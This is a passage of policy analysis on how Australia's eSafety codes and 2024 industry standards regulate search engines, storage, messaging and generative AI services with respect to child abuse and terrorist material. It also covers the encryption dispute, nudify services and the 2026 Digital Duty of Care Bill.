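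Google and Microsoft answer questions from eSafety under a separate transparency scheme. According to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), they were among eight services given notices in July 2024 that require reports on child sexual exploitation every six months for two years. The main findings from the second round included Microsoft's wider use of hash matching in Outlook attachments and OneDrive, but nothing about AI answers in search, so they are poor evidence of whether the search code works.

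In 2025 eSafety said it would look closely at compliance with the existing codes, with a view to taking action where appropriate. It does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action against a search engine under the search code. It did formally warn Google, but for inadequate answers to a transparency notice issued in February 2023, before that code existed.

The lack of enforcement could mean that the companies comply, or that eSafety has been busy with other work. Its April 2026 briefing papers show that it has investigated five social media platforms over the minimum age for accounts. In the same papers, eSafety says it will enforce the codes where a service shows "systemic" non-compliance. A few bad images from a search engine's AI would probably not meet that standard unless they were evidence of a wider failure.

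Search engines have become harder to separate from other AI tools, because a general chatbot that looks things up on the web does some of the same work. The search code covers services whose "sole or primary purpose" is to let people search an index of the web, while eSafety's guidance classes services that let users generate material with AI as designated internet services. Such a chatbot therefore most likely falls outside the search code, while an AI summary on Google falls inside it, even if both give the same answer to the same question. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion.

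## What replaced the two refused codes, and do the replacements cover AI?

Inman Grant replaced the two refused codes with industry standards that she wrote herself. Both standards require companies to look for known child abuse material and, in most cases, known terrorist material. The standard for designated internet services also deals directly with generative AI, including the standalone chatbots and image generators that the search code leaves out.

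She published drafts on 20 November 2023 and took comments until 21 December. Her office emailed 201 interested organisations and people, received 51 submissions and held two roundtables, according to the eSafety Commissioner's explanatory statement. She registered the final versions on 21 June 2024. Parliament then had until 18 November to strike them out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. Both standards took effect on 22 December 2024, about a year after the five codes she had accepted.

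### File and photo storage

The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) deals with each of eSafety's main objections to the storage rules in the refused code. A storage service must detect and remove known child abuse material. It must also have systems that effectively deter and disrupt people who use it for child exploitation or pro-terror material, new or known. A service with at least 500,000 monthly users in Australia must run a yearly programme to develop better tools. All storage services must investigate users' reports and enforce their own terms, and if eSafety takes a company to court over enforcement, the company must produce evidence of what it did.

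The duty to look for known terrorist material is narrower than the duty on abuse images. A storage service must always check for known terrorist material that people are distributing. For files that are stored but not distributed, it must act only when it has reason to suspect that a file is known terrorist material, that a user in Australia is storing it, and that more than one person has opened it. This is a sensible way to handle cases such as a journalist keeping footage of a shooting in a private folder.

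The rules treat personal and work accounts differently. When an organisation buys storage for its staff, the standard classes it as an enterprise service, which has almost no duties and does not have to detect anything.

A company also does not have to use a detection system if it is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable. This looks similar to the idea of "capability" that eSafety had disliked in the refused code. The company still makes the first judgement, but it must take appropriate alternative action, and eSafety can demand a report justifying the decision. The company's compliance reports must also describe any design features that limit its ability to find illegal material.

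### Email and messaging

The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) imposes the same duty to detect known child abuse material on email, messaging and dating services, and on games in which players can send each other links, images or videos. It sets no minimum number of users. This fills the gap that Inman Grant identified in June 2023.

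Dating services do not have to look for terrorist material, and text messages sent over the phone network are exempt from detection altogether.

Email and messaging services must also register their users with a phone number, email address or "other identifier", and keep that information for at least two years. A username might count as an identifier, so the rule may still allow anonymous messaging, but services cannot delete the information as soon as someone leaves.

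### The encryption dispute

The drafts caused a dispute because Inman Grant had dropped the industry's blanket exemption for encrypted services. Fastmail, an Australian email company, and the rights groups Digital Rights Watch and Access Now objected that the drafts threatened encryption, and opponents also sent a joint letter. eSafety replied that it did not expect companies to break encryption. That reply was only partly reassuring, because a court would apply the text of the standards and a later Commissioner might have different expectations.

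The final text sets legal limits on the detection duties. A company does not have to use a system or technology that would require it to build a systemic weakness or vulnerability into its service. If the service is end-to-end encrypted, the company does not have to create a new ability to decrypt messages or make its encryption less effective.

These limits closely match three of the four protections in the industry's head terms. The fourth was that no company had to monitor private communications. Inman Grant could hardly have kept it, because the standard requires email companies to check attachments. An encrypted service still has to take "appropriate alternative action", such as checking the parts it can read.

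How the standards apply to client-side scanning remains uncertain. Supporters can argue that it leaves encryption intact, while opponents can answer that it creates the kind of systemic weakness the standards exclude. The standards do not define "systemic weakness", so a court might have to decide.

The encryption limits also apply only to the duty to detect known material. The separate duty to deter and disrupt misuse, which includes new material, has no exception for encryption. It requires companies to use technology only where "appropriate". The factors listed for deciding this are safety, the seriousness of the material, and the size and risk of the service. They don't include privacy, although the list is not exhaustive. eSafety would still struggle to use this duty to demand something that the detection rules expressly exclude, but it could have removed the doubt by repeating the exception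 here.

In the explanatory statement for the messaging standard, the eSafety Commissioner stresses that companies do not have to scan messages for anything except verified material, and argues that the detection rules do not require tools that "interfere with privacy". The second claim is hard to accept, since software that compares every attachment with a list is inspecting private correspondence even if no person reads it. eSafety is more convincing when it argues, as a fallback, that any interference is justified because the search is narrow and the material records or promotes serious crimes.

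### Which AI services does the standard cover?

The standard for designated internet services deals with AI in three categories.

| Type of service | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High impact generative AI service | Lets users produce material with machine learning models and can generate high impact material, unless its controls make that risk immaterial | Prevent the generation of child exploitation and pro-terror material, test models, detect abuse material |
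| Model distribution platform | Offers machine learning models and lets users upload them | Require uploaders to reduce the risks of their models, and respond to misuse |
| Enterprise service, including suppliers of pre-trained models | Sells mainly to organisations, which can build the models into their own services | Provide documents on request and notify eSafety of riskier features |

For an AI service, "high impact material" means films and games that the censors would rate X18+ or refuse to classify, and publications they would rate Category 2 Restricted or refuse to classify. X18+ is the rating for films showing explicit sex between consenting adults. Violent films rated R18+, the ordinary adults-only rating, count as high impact on other services but not on AI services.

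A service's category depends on what it can produce, whatever its owner intended. An image generator sold for designing company logos falls into the first category if users can also make child abuse images with it, however few users it has.

The exception for effective controls gives companies a good reason to build filters, because a service that makes the risk immaterial is exempt from most of the duties. But the standard does not say how small a risk must be to count as immaterial, so a company that relies on the exception cannot be sure it qualifies. If people regularly get past the filters, its service may have been in the high impact category from the start, and the company may have been breaching duties it thought it did not have.

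A chatbot outside that category will usually still need a risk assessment before it launches in Australia, and the assessment must consider whether people could use the chatbot to generate high impact material. All designated internet services must also notify eSafety when they decide to add or remove a feature, unless they reasonably believe the change will not significantly increase this risk. eSafety should therefore learn about a risky new image generator before it launches, whereas under the search code it might have to wait for a compliance report.

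### What must a high impact AI service do?

At a minimum, the company must:

- use systems that prevent its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material
- regularly test its models for this risk, then promptly adjust them
- automatically detect child abuse material in training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs, and act on it
- make AI outputs distinguishable from other material, for example by embedding a marker of their origin
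- warn users in Australia who look for child abuse images that this may be a crime, and direct people who use related search terms to help or reporting services

The same services must detect and remove known abuse and terrorist material, which may mean checking pictures users upload for editing. Those with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also run a yearly development programme.

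These duties are considerably stronger than the "appropriate steps" in the search code. The standard requires systems that "prevent" the generation of illegal material, and it covers terrorist propaganda and all child exploitation material as well as abuse images. Companies must also check their training data, not just take it into account.

A note to the standard softens this for companies that cannot see or control every part of the model they use, allowing them to rely on whatever other measures are available. That is fair to a small firm that rents a model from a large developer. But a developer selling a model to businesses is an enterprise service with very few duties, so the duty to fix the model may fall on a customer that cannot do it rather than on the developer, which could do it most easily. Developers remain fully responsible for high impact services that they offer directly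 to the public.

### Platforms for sharing models

A model distribution platform, such as Hugging Face, must have terms of use that require anyone who uploads a model to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk of people using it to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone has broken this requirement, it must enforce its terms. If it learns that someone is using a model to make such material, it must take appropriate action, which can include restricting access to the model. It must also have systems to deter and disrupt such misuse.

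The platform is mostly not responsible for what people make elsewhere with a model they have downloaded. This is a large gap in practice, because removing a model from a website leaves the copies on people's own computers. The gap would be difficult to close because the platform cannot see what those copies produce.

The standard's light treatment of platforms that run the models themselves is harder to explain. Under a note in the standard, a platform is not a high impact AI service even if users can generate high impact material with a model on the site. A website with one image generator may therefore have to test it and detect abusive prompts, while a platform hosting thousands does not have those specific duties.

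The standards are also weaker on AI inside messaging apps. The Act does not treat a relevant electronic service as a designated internet service, so an image generator built into a messaging app would probably come under the messaging standard. That standard requires companies to consider AI in risk assessments, and the largest services to invest in reducing its risks. Its general duty to deter misuse also covers the creation of illegal material. But it has no detailed list like the one for AI services, and does not require companies to prevent their AI features from producing such material.

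### Action against "nudify" services

eSafety has used the designated internet services standard against "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. In September 2025 it announced a formal warning to a British company whose services people had used to make fake nudes of Australian schoolchildren. In November it announced that the company had withdrawn its services from Australia. Hugging Face also changed its terms that year after eSafety raised concerns about the misuse of models on its platform.

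The withdrawal was a success for the standard, and eSafety got it without going to court. Its effect was limited, though, because a company can block visitors who appear to be in Australia, but people can disguise their location or find another service.

Whether the standard covers these services depends mainly on the danger to children. A tool that can digitally undress a child in a photograph can produce material that the censors would refuse to classify, so it meets the threshold unless its controls are good enough. But the specific duty to prevent illegal outputs covers child exploitation and pro-terror material, not fake nudes of adults.

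Parliament has since tried to address this more directly. The Digital Duty of Care Bill gives the Commissioner power to remove nudify apps and content, according to So (2026) in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. In *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, the Senate committee that examined the bill also lists removal notices for fake nude material among the bill's main provisions.

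### DIGI's criticism of the scheme

DIGI complained that the standards departed from the codes Inman Grant had already registered. It also argued that the Act's division of the industry into sections was becoming unworkable.

The first complaint is true but not very persuasive. Inman Grant had refused the two codes because she wanted stronger duties, so the replacements were bound to differ. Still, a company that runs a search engine, an email service and a storage service now has to work with three sets of rules, and some of the differences are just in definitions and reporting dates, which don't improve safety.

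DIGI's argument about the categories is stronger. An image generator already comes under one set of rules on a search page, another in a standalone app and a third in a messaging service. The risk to a child whose photograph somebody uploads is much the same in all three. Parliament based these categories on services as they existed in 2021, and companies have since been adding similar AI features to all of them.

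An independent review of the Act also found the existing approach inadequate, but for a different reason. It concluded that codes, standards and removal powers had brought important protections but could no longer cope with the scale and complexity of online harm, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*. The review recommended a general duty of care that would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm across their services.

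### The Digital Duty of Care Bill

Parliament passed the bill in November 2026 after the government made a deal with the Greens. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the deal includes a right for individuals to sue platforms for damages. Online services will have to reduce the risks of seriously harmful material and conduct, protect children, and write a risk assessment every year. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among the companies covered, so it should matter less whether a chatbot counts as a search engine.

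The US government objected to the plan during consultation. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, quotes its concern about "rigid, one-size-fits-all platform design requirements", such as chronological feeds. The objection is more to the new duties on platform design than to the rules on abuse material.

The Department of Infrastructure's September draft starts the new duty of care on the same day it repeals the codes and standards, which would avoid a gap between them. The House of Representatives later amended the bill, so the final timetable could differ. Smalley still called it a "pending law" on the day it passed.

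Companies have to keep complying until the repeal. In November 2026, the Federal Register of Legislation still listed the designated internet services standard as in force, in its original 2024 version. Without the new law, the standard would have lasted until October 2034.

A general duty could close some of the gaps between categories, but it could also be vaguer than the rules it replaces. The 2024 standard requires an AI company to check its training data, prompts and outputs for child abuse material. If no equally specific rule replaces this one, eSafety may have to argue case by case that a careful company would have made those checks. The standards also contain the limits that protect encryption, so after the repeal, companies and their users will have to rely on whatever protection the new law provides.
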